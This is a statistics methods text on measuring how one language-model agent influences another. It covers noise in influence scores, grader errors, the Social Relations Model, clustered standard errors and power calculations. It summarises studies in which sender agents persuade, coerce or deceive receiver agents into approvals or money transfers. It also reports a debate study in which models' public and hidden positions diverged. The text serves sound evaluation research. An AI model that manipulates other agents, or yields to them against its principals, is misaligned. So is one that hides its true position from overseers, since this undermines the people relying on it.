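Laustsen and colleagues' scoring method shows what can go wrong when each item has few repetitions. In round 1, both models label a text on their own ten times and explain each answer. In each of ten repetitions in round 2, the receiver sees one of its own answers with the explanation, alongside an opposing answer and explanation from the sender, and labels the text again. As before, the shift is the share of answers with the sender's label, y, in round 2 minus the share in round 1. Positive shifts (influence) and negative shifts (backfiring) go into separate scores. If both models gave both labels in round 1, round 2 tests the item in both directions, with the sender supporting a different label in each, and the influence score adds the positive shifts from the two directions.

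The items fall into seven groups, depending on whether each model always gave one label, always gave the other, or gave both. The influence score is the unweighted average of the seven group averages. For qwen-72b as receiver and llama-70b as sender, the group averages in the sarcasm test run from 0.07 to 0.23, and their mean is the 0.13 given earlier. The backfiring score averages only the three groups in which the receiver gave both labels, because a receiver that never chose the sender's label cannot choose it less often. For the same pair, that score is −0.58. The two scores are not directly comparable because one averages seven groups and the other averages three. Averaged over all seven groups, backfiring would be about −0.25.

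#### Influence from noise alone

Separating positive from negative shifts before averaging turns noise into apparent influence. Imagine a receiver that chooses each label with probability 50% in both rounds, whatever the sender writes. Its share of y might be 4 out of 10 in round 1 and 6 out of 10 in round 2, which counts as an influence of 0.2. On another item the shares might be 6 and 4, which counts as backfiring. The average shift is zero, but the average of the positive part is not. For two independent sets of M answers with the same probability p, it is approximately

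apparent influence ≈ √(p(1 − p)/(πM))

With p = 0.5 and M = 10, this gives 0.09; the exact value is 0.088. For items tested in both directions, the score includes two such shifts, so their apparent influence is about 0.18. At p = 0.1, the exact value for one direction is 0.05, and it is zero if the receiver never varies.

Adding items does not reduce this error, because every item contributes a positive amount on average. Adding repetitions does, but going from 10 to 40 only halves it, from 0.088 to 0.044. The absolute changes on the personality questionnaire had the same problem.

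Most published influence scores are far too large for this to explain, since they usually exceed 0.5. It matters more for low scores and for pairs of a model with a copy of itself. The copies can disagree only on items where the model sometimes gives one label and sometimes the other, so these scores come entirely from the noisiest items.

In the commonsense test, qwen-72b facing a copy of itself has an influence score of 0.45 and a backfiring score of −0.45. Random variation would produce about 0.18 and −0.18. These scores are also hard to interpret because a receiver that becomes more decisive would push both further from zero, even if it didn't favour the sender's side. Suppose the receiver was split evenly between "yes" and "no" in round 1, but always picks "yes" after reading both explanations, no matter which came from the sender. Its shift toward the sender's label is +0.5 when the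 sender argues for "yes" and −0.5 when the sender argues for "no".

Either of two changes would remove the false influence from random variation. The researcher can use five of the ten repetitions in each round to decide which items shifted positively, then measure the size of the shift in the other five. If the sender has no effect, the measured shift will average zero. Alternatively, the researcher can collect round 1 twice and calculate the influence score between the two sets of answers. No agent influenced another in between, so this score is what noise alone produces on those items.

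#### Receivers that keep their answer

The backfiring score has a problem that no number of repetitions would solve. Suppose again that a receiver is split evenly between two labels in round 1. In round 2, the software shows it one of its own "no" answers and a sender's "yes". If the receiver keeps the answer shown as its own, it answers "no" ten times out of ten. The share of "yes" falls from 50% to zero, and the method records backfiring of −0.5, even though the sender's "yes" did not cause the drop.

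A sensitivity test suggests that this happened with qwen-72b. When Laustsen and colleagues removed the receiver's own answer from the round-2 prompt, qwen-72b's backfiring against llama-70b almost disappeared, going from −0.58 to −0.03, and its influence score rose from 0.13 to 0.76. When llama-70b was the receiver, its backfiring barely changed (−0.27 to −0.23), so it must have another cause. Round 1 is the wrong baseline for a receiver that rereads its own answer. A better baseline would show the receiver that same answer and ask it to reconsider without input from the other model.

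#### The margin of error

Laustsen and colleagues report a margin of error of at most 0.01 for every combination of models and task. They calculate it by propagating the standard error of each probability, √(p(1 − p)/M), to the final score. If all ten answers agree, the estimated p is 0 or 1 and this standard error is zero. That is much too small for a single item, because a receiver that picks the other label 26% of the time will still give the same answer all ten times about 5% of the time.

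Averaged over many items, the estimated variance p(1 − p)/M is (M − 1)/M times the true variance, so it is 10% too low when M = 10. This makes the standard error only about 5% too small. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects the bias in the variance estimate.

Reused explanations are a bigger problem. If a receiver gave a label only once in round 1, all ten round-2 runs that need this label contain the same explanation. The runs share whatever is unusual about that explanation, so averaging them removes less noise than averaging ten independent runs would.

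The formula's largest omission is item noise. In the commonsense test, llama-70b has an influence score of 0.62 with Google's gemma-27b as sender. This score is an average over seven groups of between 30 and 842 instances, all weighted equally. If the receiver either always or never adopts the sender's label on a given item, item noise makes the margin roughly 0.03, three times the stated maximum. That is still small next to 0.62, so the main findings hold, but differences of a few hundredths between senders may not. In the sarcasm test, many groups have thousands of texts, so the stated margin is more accurate.

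### What grading errors do to an effect

So far the receiver's decision has been a known fact. Many studies instead ask a grader, usually another language model, to read the transcript and judge what happened. Let *sensitivity* be the probability that the grader records an approval when there was one, and *specificity* the probability that it records none when there was none. If the true approval rate is p, the recorded rate is

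recorded rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The same formula holds in both arms. Subtracting one from the other removes the part that does not depend on p and leaves

recorded effect = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true effect

If the grader correctly labels 85% of approvals and 85% of non-approvals, the measured effect is 0.70 times the true effect, so a true effect of 20 points appears as 14. The number of runs needed to detect an effect is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the effect. When approval rates are near 50%, grading errors hardly change the variance, so the study needs about 1/0.70² ≈ 2 times as many runs as it would with error-free grading.

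Grading errors increase the number of runs needed by more when approvals are rare. In the running example, the true rates of 5% and 10% would be recorded as 18.5% and 22%. Most of the recorded approvals would be false, which adds variance as well as shrinking the measured difference. The study would need almost five times as many runs as with an error-free grader. A grader with a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of only 71% has the same multiplier of 0.70, but the study would need just 1.7 times as many runs. For rare outcomes, a grader that misses some approvals is much better than one that records false ones.

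A researcher who knows the two error rates can divide the recorded effect by the multiplier. This corrects the size of the effect but increases its standard error by the same factor, so it does not recover the lost power. The error rates are also estimated from a sample of checked transcripts, so the final interval should include their uncertainty.

All this assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes in both arms. That is doubtful in an influence experiment, because the influence arm contains text written to persuade, which may mislead the grader too. Suppose the true approval rate is 5% in both arms and sensitivity is 85%, but specificity is 95% in the comparison arm and 85% in the influence arm. The recorded approval rates are then 9% and 18.5%, so the study reports an effect of 9.5 percentage points when the true effect is zero.

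#### Why more runs do not remove a grader's bias

A grader's errors, like the effects, have a random part and a lasting part. The random part varies between readings of the same transcript, so it averages out over many runs. Averaging doesn't remove the lasting part, because it is the same in every run. For example, a model that tends to mistake polite acknowledgement for agreement will keep doing so at the same rate however many transcripts it grades.

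Suppose each possible grader would distort the measured effect by some fixed amount, and these amounts vary between graders with variance σ²(grader). If J randomly chosen graders score every run, the variance of the average effect gains a third term:

σ²(item)/N + σ²(run)/(NM) + σ²(grader)/J

The new term contains neither N nor M, so only adding graders reduces it, and only to the extent that their biases differ. If all the available models misread the same kind of sentence, adding more graders will not help, and the researcher needs to compare the grades with something other than a model's judgement.

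### What validation has found

In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026), one agent asked another for part of its $100 in each of 1,049 games. A grader model read each reply twice to record a simple fact, how much money the receiver had committed, and the two readings gave the same amount in 98.4% of 8,882 cases.

Two people also labelled 300 of the replies. On the 60 drawn at random, the grader's average error was $0.22, while the two people differed by $0.10. All of the grader's errors went in the same direction. So the grader was highly consistent but slightly biased, and having it read each reply a third time would not have revealed the bias. Such errors also add up within a game instead of cancelling. Games averaged between eight and nine graded replies, and Sadab and colleagues estimate a typical error of $1.76 per game.

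This error accounts for 0.7% of the variance in outcomes, which is negligible for their purposes. It also barely affects a comparison between two ways of phrasing the request, because the same bias affects both. Comparisons between receiving models are less reliable, since the size of the error differed between them in the full sample, perhaps because some state their commitments less plainly. However, that sample deliberately included many difficult replies, some of them from one particular receiver, so it cannot show whether the error differs between receivers in general.

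Measured agreement between the grader and the human labels depends heavily on which cases are checked. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 if two raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. On whether the receiver had committed any money, kappa was 0.86 for the random replies but only 0.41 for all 300. The random sample shows how well the grader performs in ordinary use, while the hard cases are useful for finding where it fails but would give a misleading overall error rate.

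Smith and colleagues score their main outcome with software instead of a grader model. In the review tests, the software reads the decision that the receiver submits through a tool, and in the scheduling test it scores the agreed slot. Grading error therefore cannot affect the assignment effects in these four tests. But it does affect the estimates that depend on what the sender did, because a grader model decides whether a run contained persuasion, a threat, a refusal or a changed proposal.

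To check the grader, 247 people rated 300 transcripts. They agreed with it on 75% of these yes-or-no judgements (kappa 0.45). This is lower than the agreement in the negotiation study, but the people agreed with each other even less, on 68% of judgements in the 53 transcripts that two of them rated (kappa 0.27). If every judgement has a right answer and all raters make independent errors at a constant rate, two people who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of judgements. A grader that agrees with such people 75% of the time would then be right about 92% of the time. This calculation is rough, but it predicts that the grader should match about 87% of the judgements on which both people agree, and the actual figure was 84%.

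The weak point is the assumption that each case has a right answer. Smith and colleagues read 48 of the disagreements and attributed only 12 to clear grader errors. Almost all of the rest came from ambiguous instructions, so better definitions would help more than a better grader. For example, the grader counted any offer to change the proposal, while the raters ignored offers made after the receiver had rejected it.

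Raters confirmed 77% of the grader's findings of attempted persuasion but only 43% of its findings of refusal. In some of the false refusals, the sender had declined a request from the receiver, not an instruction from its own side. In a separate audit of 104 transcripts, 23% of the grader's findings of false claims were wrong. Smith and colleagues then removed five common types of mistake from all transcripts, which eliminated about 6% of the findings, so a fair number of wrong ones probably remain.

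A grader that overlooks attempts makes each attempt seem more effective than it was, whereas errors in grading the outcome usually make influence seem weaker. For example, if the grader had missed 15% of the threats in the coercion runs, the true rise in threats would be 72.5% instead of 61.6%, and the complier effect would be 8.1 points instead of about 9.5.

The research forum is the only one of the five tests in which a model also grades the outcome. People checked 300 transcripts, all from the other four tests, so no human validation supports the 21.4-point effect of persuasion on the forum.

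The grader recorded a change of direction in only about 4% of the comparison runs, so false positives must be rare when the sender has no hidden objective. In the influence runs, however, a receiver might discuss the sender's idea at length and then reject it, and the grader could wrongly count this as a change of direction. To check for this, people could read a random sample of forum transcripts from each arm, without knowing which arm they came from, and compare the grader's error rates between the two.

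## How far do results from a few models and prompts apply elsewhere?

Smith and colleagues used three receivers in their review tests. With enough runs, a researcher could learn almost exactly how far persuasion shifts those three, but would learn very little about other receivers, just as repeating the same items reveals little about new ones.

### Fixed and random factors

A factor in an experiment, such as the receiver, is *fixed* if the conclusions concern only the models tested, and *random* if those models stand for a larger population. A company choosing between two models to review its code can treat the receiver as fixed because only those two matter. Someone who concludes that language models in general are easily talked out of their objections is treating the receiver as random, perhaps unintentionally.

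The same data can support a claim about the receivers tested without supporting one about receivers in general. Suppose that persuasion raises approvals for some receivers and lowers them for others, with an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across receivers. A researcher draws three receivers at random and runs each one 100 times per arm. If run noise is the same as in the 5% and 10% example, the estimated average effect for these three receivers has a standard error of about 2 points. But their true average effect will typically be 11 points away from zero, so about 70% of such studies would find a significant effect. Those studies would be right that persuasion affects their three receivers on average, but it would be wrong to generalize that result to all receivers.

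Psychologists often generalise too far from a few words, faces or therapists. Judd, Westfall and Kenny think this explains many failed replications (*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, 2016).

Researchers choose models that are popular, cheap or easy to access rather than drawing them at random, and companies keep replacing those models. A standard error that treats the models as a random sample therefore estimates only how much the result would vary if the study had used other models of the same sort. Future models may differ in ways that this estimate does not cover, but it is still a much better guide to other models than a standard error based on run noise alone.

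### Separating the sender from the receiver

How many senders and receivers a study needs depends on how much each varies. The standard way to find out is the *Social Relations Model*, which the psychologists Kenny and La Voie developed in the late 1970s and published in 1984. It splits each outcome into five parts:

outcome = mean + sender effect + receiver effect + pair effect + run noise

The sender effect is how much more approval a sender gets than the average sender, whoever the receiver is. The receiver effect is how much more readily a receiver approves than the average receiver. The pair effect is whatever remains when a particular sender does unusually well or badly with a particular receiver. (Psychologists call the person whose behaviour they measure the actor and the other person the partner, so here the receiver is the actor.)

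Imagine two senders and two receivers with these true approval rates:

| | Receiver C | Receiver D |
|---|---|---|
| Sender A | 10% | 40% |
| Sender B | 20% | 70% |

Researchers who tested only the pairs A–C and B–D would find rates of 10% and 70%, and could not tell whether B is persuasive or D is easy to persuade. The full table separates the two effects. D's average is 55%, 20 points above the overall mean of 35%, and B's average is 45%, 10 points above it. Adding these effects to the mean predicts 65% for B with D. The actual rate is 70%, so the pair effect is 5 points.

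In a *round robin*, every agent meets every other agent in both roles, so N agents form N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Kenny (1998), in *Social Relations Modeling Information*, gives four as the minimum number of agents. In a *block design*, one group sends and another receives, as with the six senders and three receivers of Smith and colleagues. Both designs work because each sender faces several receivers and each receiver faces several senders. (A round robin needs a small correction because no agent meets itself. A persuasive agent looks slightly too resistant as a receiver, since it never faces its own persuasion.)

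Testing a model only with a copy of itself cannot separate how readily it accommodates a partner from how strongly it influences one. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah et al., 2026), two copies of a model debated a decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript, for five rounds. In each round, an agent took a public position and a confidential one that its partner never saw. In one condition, the prompt described a shared history that gave one of the agents something to lose by disagreeing openly. That agent's two positions differed in 9% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini may accommodate its partner more readily, or it may be a more forceful partner. Pairing each model with the others would separate these two explanations.

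If each pair has only one run, researchers cannot separate a pair effect from run noise, even with a full table. If the rates above came from such an experiment, the extra 5 points for B with D could be chance. Back and Kenny (2010), in *The Social Relations Model*, therefore require at least two observations per pair. To estimate the pair-effect variance, the researcher removes the sender and receiver effects from the pair averages, then subtracts the part of the remaining variance due to run noise, as with items.

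### What fifteen agents can show

Sadab and colleagues applied this model to their $100 negotiation game. Fifteen agents played a round robin, with four or six games for each of the 210 ordered pairs. The table gives the share of the variance in the amount transferred, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | All agents | Without two agents fine-tuned by the researchers | Also without the three receivers that gave least |
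|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,049 | 779 | 599 |
| Receiver | 47% (40 to 53) | 29% (23 to 39) | 22% (17 to 31) |
| Sender | 2% (2 to 9) | 2% (1 to 11) | 4% (3 to 15) |

With all agents included, the pair effect accounts for 3% and run noise for 48%. On average, receivers gave away between 0% and 83.5% of their money, depending on the model, while senders obtained between 9% and 32%. Technical failures ended half of the weakest sender's games with no transfer. Without those games, the sender share falls to 1.2%.

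A single agent accounts for 53% of the variation between the fifteen receivers, measured by squared distance from the mean in the published averages. This agent is a version of Qwen3-8B that Sadab and colleagues trained on 8,000 persuasive dialogues, which contained almost no examples of declining a request. It gave away 83.5% of its money, compared with 12.4% for the original model.

The second column is probably the best guide to models in ordinary use, because it excludes agents based on their origin, not their results. The last column also excludes three receivers because they gave away almost nothing, and excluding them was bound to reduce the variation between receivers.

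The intervals in the table understate the uncertainty about agents in general. Sadab and colleagues note that they describe only this group, because the bootstrap resamples games but keeps the same agents. If the fifteen receivers were a random sample from a normal distribution, the interval for the receiver share of 47% would run from about 32% to 69%. Even that interval is too narrow, because one agent is so far from the rest. The agents are also related, since their underlying models come from only eight developers, and two of the three receivers that gave least are versions of Grok.

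The data still support the rougher conclusion that receivers differed much more than senders did in this game. This remained true whichever agents Sadab and colleagues removed, but it may not hold in other tasks. Every receiver was instructed to keep as much money as possible, so part of the receiver share may reflect how strictly each model follows that instruction.

The small sender share means only that these fifteen senders had similar success, so the choice of sender could still matter. Sadab and colleagues also trained a small model on messages from two of the stronger senders, which raised its average gain from 44% to 68% of the money against two receivers not used in the training. An earlier attempt with a partly different pair of receivers gave a smaller increase that could have been chance. An attacker who optimises a sender may therefore do better than any sender in the tournament.

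The variance shares also apply to single games. Averaging five games per pair would reduce the noise from 48% of the original variance to about 10%, and the receiver would then account for 76% of the remaining variance. Studies that average over different numbers of games per pair can therefore report very different shares for the same agents.

The estimated pair effect is small but imprecise. If the noise were normally distributed, the 95% interval would be roughly 0% to 6%. If the pair effect is small, a researcher could predict how two agents would do together from each one's average results with others. At 3%, such predictions would typically be off by about $6, even if the averages were known exactly.

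Agents that were good at getting money were not noticeably better at keeping it (correlation 0.17). However, with only fifteen agents, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.37 to 0.63, so a strong positive link remains possible.

### How few receivers limit precision

Laustsen and colleagues also found that models vary more as receivers of influence than as senders. They calculated each model's average influence score as a receiver (its susceptibility) and as a sender (its persuasiveness) on each of three labelling tasks. The standard deviation was 0.19 for susceptibility and 0.10 for persuasiveness.

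Those standard deviations cover twelve combinations of four models and three tasks, so they mix differences between models with differences between tasks. Averaging over the tasks first gives susceptibilities of about 0.85 for gemma-27b, 0.63 for llama-70b, 0.47 for gpt-20b and 0.44 for qwen-72b. The standard deviation of these four averages is also 0.19, so that figure describes reasonably well how much the four models differ. It is a very rough estimate for models in general, because with four models the 95% interval runs from 0.11 to beyond 0.5, the largest standard deviation possible on a scale from 0 to 1.

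Suppose that 0.19 is right and a researcher wants the average effect over all receivers. With S senders, R receivers and n runs for each pair, the variance of the estimated average is

σ²(sender)/S + σ²(receiver)/R + σ²(pair)/(SR) + σ²(run)/(SRn)

The first three variances describe how much the influence effect differs between models, and the last describes run noise. Adding runs reduces only the last term. With three receivers, the second term alone gives a standard error of 0.19/√3 ≈ 0.11, no matter how many senders or runs the study has.

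A small number of receivers also widens the 95% interval, as a small number of runs does. With three receivers, it extends 4.3 standard errors to each side. The table assumes unlimited senders and runs:

| Receivers | Standard error | 95% interval | Chance of detecting an average effect of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 | ±0.47 | 9% |
| 6 | 0.08 | ±0.20 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.06 | ±0.14 | 32% |
| 15 | 0.05 | ±0.11 | 47% |
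| 30 | 0.03 | ±0.07 | 80% |

The last column shows a general result about experiments in which every member of one sample is paired with every member of another. If one sample stays small, enlarging the other raises power only up to a limit, which can be far below 100%. Judd and colleagues give an example in which people judge faces, each arm uses different faces, and the true effect is half a standard deviation. If the faces account for 30% of the variance, power cannot exceed roughly 20% with eight faces or about 70% with 32, however many people take part.

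Judd and colleagues advise enlarging the smaller sample if the two samples vary about equally. In a study with 10 faces and 300 people, adding 10 faces helps much more than adding 10 people. In influence experiments, the evidence so far suggests that receivers vary more than senders, which is another reason to add receivers. Six senders and three receivers form 18 ordered pairs, and so do three senders and six receivers. If the standard deviation is 0.10 for senders and 0.19 for receivers, the standard error is 0.12 with three receivers and 0.10 with six, ignoring pair effects and run noise.

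Using the same receivers in both arms is even more important. In the negotiation game, the standard deviation between receivers was about 22 points. If a study used three random receivers in one arm and three others in the other, the arm averages would typically differ by 18 points even if the treatment had no effect.

It is hard to predict how a model will behave without testing it. Laustsen and colleagues compared large and small models from three developers and found that the larger models had no consistent advantage when the two models differed. In the Gemma and Llama families, the small model was about as influential as the large one, or more so.

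Testing a model against its own copy is no substitute for testing it against others. In the sarcasm test, gpt-20b as receiver had a score of 0.67 with its own copy and an average of 0.14 with the other three models. (Part of this gap may come from the noisier items in tests between copies.)

Pair effects also seem larger in this study than in the negotiation game. In the sarcasm test, llama-70b moved qwen-72b by 0.13, while the other two models moved it by 0.52 on average. But llama-70b moved gpt-20b by 0.11, nearly as much as the other senders' average of 0.16. A ranking of senders based on only one of these receivers could therefore be misleading.

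### Pairs that share a model

The 210 ordered pairs in a round robin of 15 agents are not independent observations. If one agent gives away most of its money, all 14 pairs in which it is the receiver will have high transfers. The variance shares from Sadab and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.76 between the average results of two pairs with the same receiver, but only about 0.03 for two pairs with the same sender.

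Across all games, receivers gave away an average of 21% of their money. The standard error of this average depends heavily on what counts as independent:

| Treated as independent | Number | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,049 | 1.0 |
| Ordered pairs | 210 | 1.8 |
| Agents | 15 | 5.9 |

The last row is the right one for a claim about agents in general. Clustering the standard errors by pair accounts for repeated games between the same two agents, but it gives only the second row.

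Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, extend cluster-robust standard errors to this problem. For a simple average over D pairs, the method takes each pair's deviation from the mean. It multiplies the deviations of every two pairs that share a model, along with each deviation by itself, and adds up the products:

variance of the mean ≈ Σ (deviation of pair d × deviation of pair d′) / D²

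The sum counts each combination of pairs in both orders. The method assumes that pairs with no model in common are independent, so the sum includes a product for A–B and A–C but not for A–B and C–D. If pairs that share a model tend to deviate in the same direction, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

In political science, where the pairs are usually countries, ignoring shared members has made standard errors much too small. Carlson, Incerti and Aronow (2021), in *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations*, reanalysed 22 studies and found that the published standard errors were on average about half as large as those that account for shared members. Even so, 67% of the originally significant findings remained significant.

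Most influence studies have too few models for the method to work well. In simulations with 20 to 150 units, Aronow and colleagues found it quite reliable once there were about 50 to 100 units. With three models, it fails because the estimated standard error is always zero. Any two ordered pairs among three models share at least one model, so the sum includes every product of deviations and equals the square of the total deviation, which is always zero.

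With few models, it is safer to average each receiver's results over all senders and treat the receivers as the observations. This works when senders vary little, as in the negotiation game. Repeating the analysis without each model in turn shows how much the results depend on any one model. For example, the average share given away falls from 21% to 16% when the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B is left out as a receiver.

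Neither approach accounts for related models. Carlson and colleagues warn that the standard errors are still too small when pairs without a common member depend on each other. Two models from one developer may share training data and methods, so a pair that includes Grok 4 and another that includes Grok 4.1 Fast are unlikely to be fully independent.

### How much depends on the prompt

The wording and layout of the prompt are further choices that a study usually makes only once. Laustsen and colleagues tested how much some of them mattered for qwen-72b and llama-70b in the sarcasm test. The main experiment showed the receiver its own earlier answer and the sender's, and two variants removed part of this information:

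| What the receiver saw | qwen-72b influenced by llama-70b | llama-70b influenced by qwen-72b |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers, with explanations | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Both answers, without explanations | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Only the sender's answer, with its explanation | 0.76 | 0.53 |

When the prompt leaves out qwen-72b's own answer, its score rises by far more than the stated margin of error of 0.01. That margin covers repeats of the same experiment but not a change of prompt. In the main experiment, llama-70b is much easier to influence than qwen-72b, but the reverse is true in both variants.

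Some other settings made almost no difference. Changing the sender's temperature to 0.2 or 1.2 moved the scores by at most 0.01. It would be hard to guess in advance which choices matter, and they can differ between models. For example, llama-70b barely reacted when its own answer was removed.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues also found that results depended on the model. In their debates, they used two versions of a prompt that discouraged open disagreement, one referring to the agents' shared past and the other to future consequences. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the public and confidential positions differed in just over 90% of cases with either version. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rate was 31% with the first version and 0% with the second. Each rate covers only 15 debates in three scenarios, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the two models is large enough that it is hard to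 attribute to chance.

Whether to average over prompts depends on how they differ. A receiver that sees its earlier answer is in a different situation from one that does not, and the average of 0.13 and 0.76 describes neither. The researcher should choose the situation that matches the intended use, or report both. For example, a code reviewer that continues a conversation can see its earlier verdict, but a new copy asked for a second opinion might not.

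Different phrasings of the same instruction are more like items, because the researcher could just as well have used any of them. It therefore makes sense to treat phrasing as random and use several phrasings, each in both arms. If the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between phrasings, the standard error for the average effect across phrasings is at least 10 points in a study with one phrasing and at least 4.5 points in a study with five. Using five phrasings needs no extra runs, since 100 runs per arm can be split into 20 per phrasing.

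## How many runs are needed to detect an effect of a given size?

With 100 runs per arm, a study has only a 27% chance of detecting a sender's effect if the sender doubles the approval rate from 5% to 10%. A researcher can calculate in advance how many runs would raise that chance.

### The formula for two approval rates

An effect is significant at the 5% level if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors (SE) from zero. Over many repetitions of a study, the estimates scatter around the true effect δ, and 80% of them are above δ − 0.84 × SE, because 0.84 standard deviations below the mean is the point that cuts off the lowest fifth of a normal distribution. For 80% power, that point has to equal the significance threshold:

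δ − 0.84 × SE = 1.96 × SE, so δ = 2.80 × SE

With n runs in each arm, SE² is [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)]/n. Substituting this and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80. For 5% against 10%, this is 7.85 × 0.1375/0.0025, or about 430 runs per arm.

| Approval rate without influence | With influence | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 8,150 |
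| 5% | 7.5% | 1,470 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 20% | 72 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |

Because n depends on 1/δ², halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs. Detecting 50% against 55% takes 4.1 times as many runs as detecting 50% against 60%. At low rates the increase is a bit smaller, because a lower approval rate in the influence arm also has less variance. In the table, 5% against 7.5% takes 3.4 times as many runs as 5% against 10%. Variance is largest at 50%, so a 5-point effect takes 3.6 times as many runs from a 50% baseline as from a 5% baseline.

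If the budget fixes the number of runs, the same equation gives the minimum detectable effect, 2.80 × SE. With 100 runs per arm, a study has 80% power for a rise from 5% to 17%, or from 50% to 69%. With 1,000 runs per arm, it can detect a rise from 5% to about 8%.

### Runs that are not independent

In the formula, n is the number of independent observations. If each run supplies several observations, the researcher multiplies n by the design effect. The highest design effect estimated for SocCogEval's groups of eight is 1.9, which raises the requirement per arm from 430 observations to about 820 agents, or 103 runs.

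Other kinds of grouping can reduce precision far more. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on maths problems made by changing the details of a template, and estimated a correlation of 0.74 between problems from the same template. With ten problems per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 ≈ 7.7. Going from five problems per template to ten would reduce the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%, so a researcher who wants more precision needs more templates.

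When both arms use the same items, the researcher can plan with the item and run variances instead. Miller derives a formula for this case, which in the notation used earlier is

N = 7.85 × [σ²(item) + σ²(run)/M] / δ²

where N is the number of items and M the number of runs per item in each arm. With the earlier illustrative variances of 0.04 and 0.16, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 630 items with one run each, 250 items with four runs each, and 126 items with unlimited runs. With fewer than 126 items, no number of replicates would give 80% power for a conclusion about items of this kind in general.

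### Power by simulation

Formulas become awkward when scenarios, senders and receivers all vary and the analysis has to adjust for them. The researcher can then estimate power by simulating the whole study:

1. Run a small pilot that includes both arms and several items and models.
2. From the pilot, estimate the average approval rate in the comparison arm, and how much approval rates and effects vary between items, senders and receivers.
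3. Choose an effect size and invent a dataset. Draw an approval rate and an effect for each item and ordered pair from the estimated distributions, then draw an approval or rejection for every planned run.
4. Apply the planned analysis to the invented data, including any correction for multiple tests.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a thousand times or more. The share of datasets with a significant result is the power for that effect size.

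The researcher then varies the effect size or the number of runs until the power reaches 80%. With 1,000 simulated datasets, an estimate of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Simulating an effect of zero also checks the planned analysis. If much more than 5% of those datasets give a significant result, the analysis is wrong, perhaps because it ignores some dependence in the data.

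The quality of the pilot data limits how accurate a simulation can be. Qiu used pilots of different sizes to predict how much a score's standard deviation would grow if 100 problems came from 10 templates instead of 100. With six source questions in the pilot, most predictions were between 38% too low and 20% too high. With 15, most were between 11% too low and 16% too high. Qiu recommends using at least 15 source questions, with several problems from each.

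A pilot with one model may also give poor estimates for another. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between tasks from the same code repository mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across submitted agents. With 20 tasks per repository, that range would give design effects from 1.1 to 2.4.

### What Smith and colleagues could detect

Smith and colleagues planned their study by simulation, using a pilot of persuasion and coercion in the data-protection review. The pilot's approval rate in the comparison arm was 4.8%. To allow for greater variation in the other tests, they multiplied the pilot's estimates of variability by 1.5. With 100 replicates per arm for each pair and scenario, they calculated these minimum detectable effects at 80% power:

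| Effect estimated for | Runs in both arms | Tests corrected for | Minimum detectable effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, three scenarios (data protection) | 600 | 216 | 13–14 |
| One pair, two scenarios (code) | 400 | 216 | 17 |
| One pair, one scenario (methods, scheduling) | 200 | 216 | 24–25 |
| One tactic in one environment, all 18 pairs | 3,600–10,800 | 12 | 4–7 |
| One tactic across the three review environments | 21,600 | 3 | 2 |

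Approval for a single pair in the methods review could therefore rise from 5% to 25%, and the test would still have a good chance of finding no significant effect. For persuasion, 20 of the 50 testable pair-level effects in the review environments were not significant, and most of those 20 results provide little evidence about whether the sender has influence. Effects among runs with an attempt are even harder to detect, because the plan allowed for only 40 usable runs per arm. With one scenario, no effect below 40 points would reach 80% power.

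For single pairs, the simple formula gives nearly the same answers as the simulation. With the stricter threshold for 216 tests and a comparison rate of 8%, it gives 13, 16 and 24 to 25 points. The comparison rate has to be 8%, not the pilot's 4.8%, because the simulation raised any approval probability below 1% to 1%. If the simulated differences between pairs and scenarios were normally distributed, this alone would raise the average to about 8%.

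That was realistic, since the comparison arm's actual approval rate in the review tests was 7.7%. But the rate varied from 2% to 19% between pairs, and higher rates mean more noise. For Grok 4.20 as sender and Gemma as receiver in the methods review, the standard error was 6.7 points, so the minimum detectable effect was about 30 points.

The assumptions about how much effects vary between scenarios are less secure. The simulation used a standard deviation of 3.9 points for persuasion and 2.4 for coercion. Smith and colleagues also used the coercion figure for deception, which the pilot had not covered. In the main study, the average effects of persuasion in the three review environments were 16, 27 and 10 points, a standard deviation of 9. The standard deviation was 7 for coercion and 12 for deception. These figures measure variation between environments, not between scenarios within one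 environment, but they are two to five times as large as the simulation assumed, so the pilot probably underestimated how much effects vary.

A pilot in one environment could hardly have estimated the standard deviation better. The data-protection review has three scenarios, and a standard deviation estimated from three values has a 95% interval that runs from about half to six times the estimate. Multiplying the estimate by 1.5 covers only a small part of that range.

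The planned analysis also treats the scenarios as fixed, so the detectable effects apply only to the one to three scenarios in each environment, not to reviews of that kind in general.

### What pooling buys and hides

Pooling 18 pairs multiplies the number of runs by 18, which divides the standard error by about 4. It also means fewer tests, so each needs less correction. The result is an average, which may not describe any of the pairs. Averaging the published effects of persuasion over the six senders gives these results for each receiver:

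| Receiver | Data-protection review, change in approval (points) | Scheduling, change in the sender's score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3 | −31 |
| gemma-4-31b-it | +23 | +12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +28 | +18 |
| All three | +16 | −0.3 |

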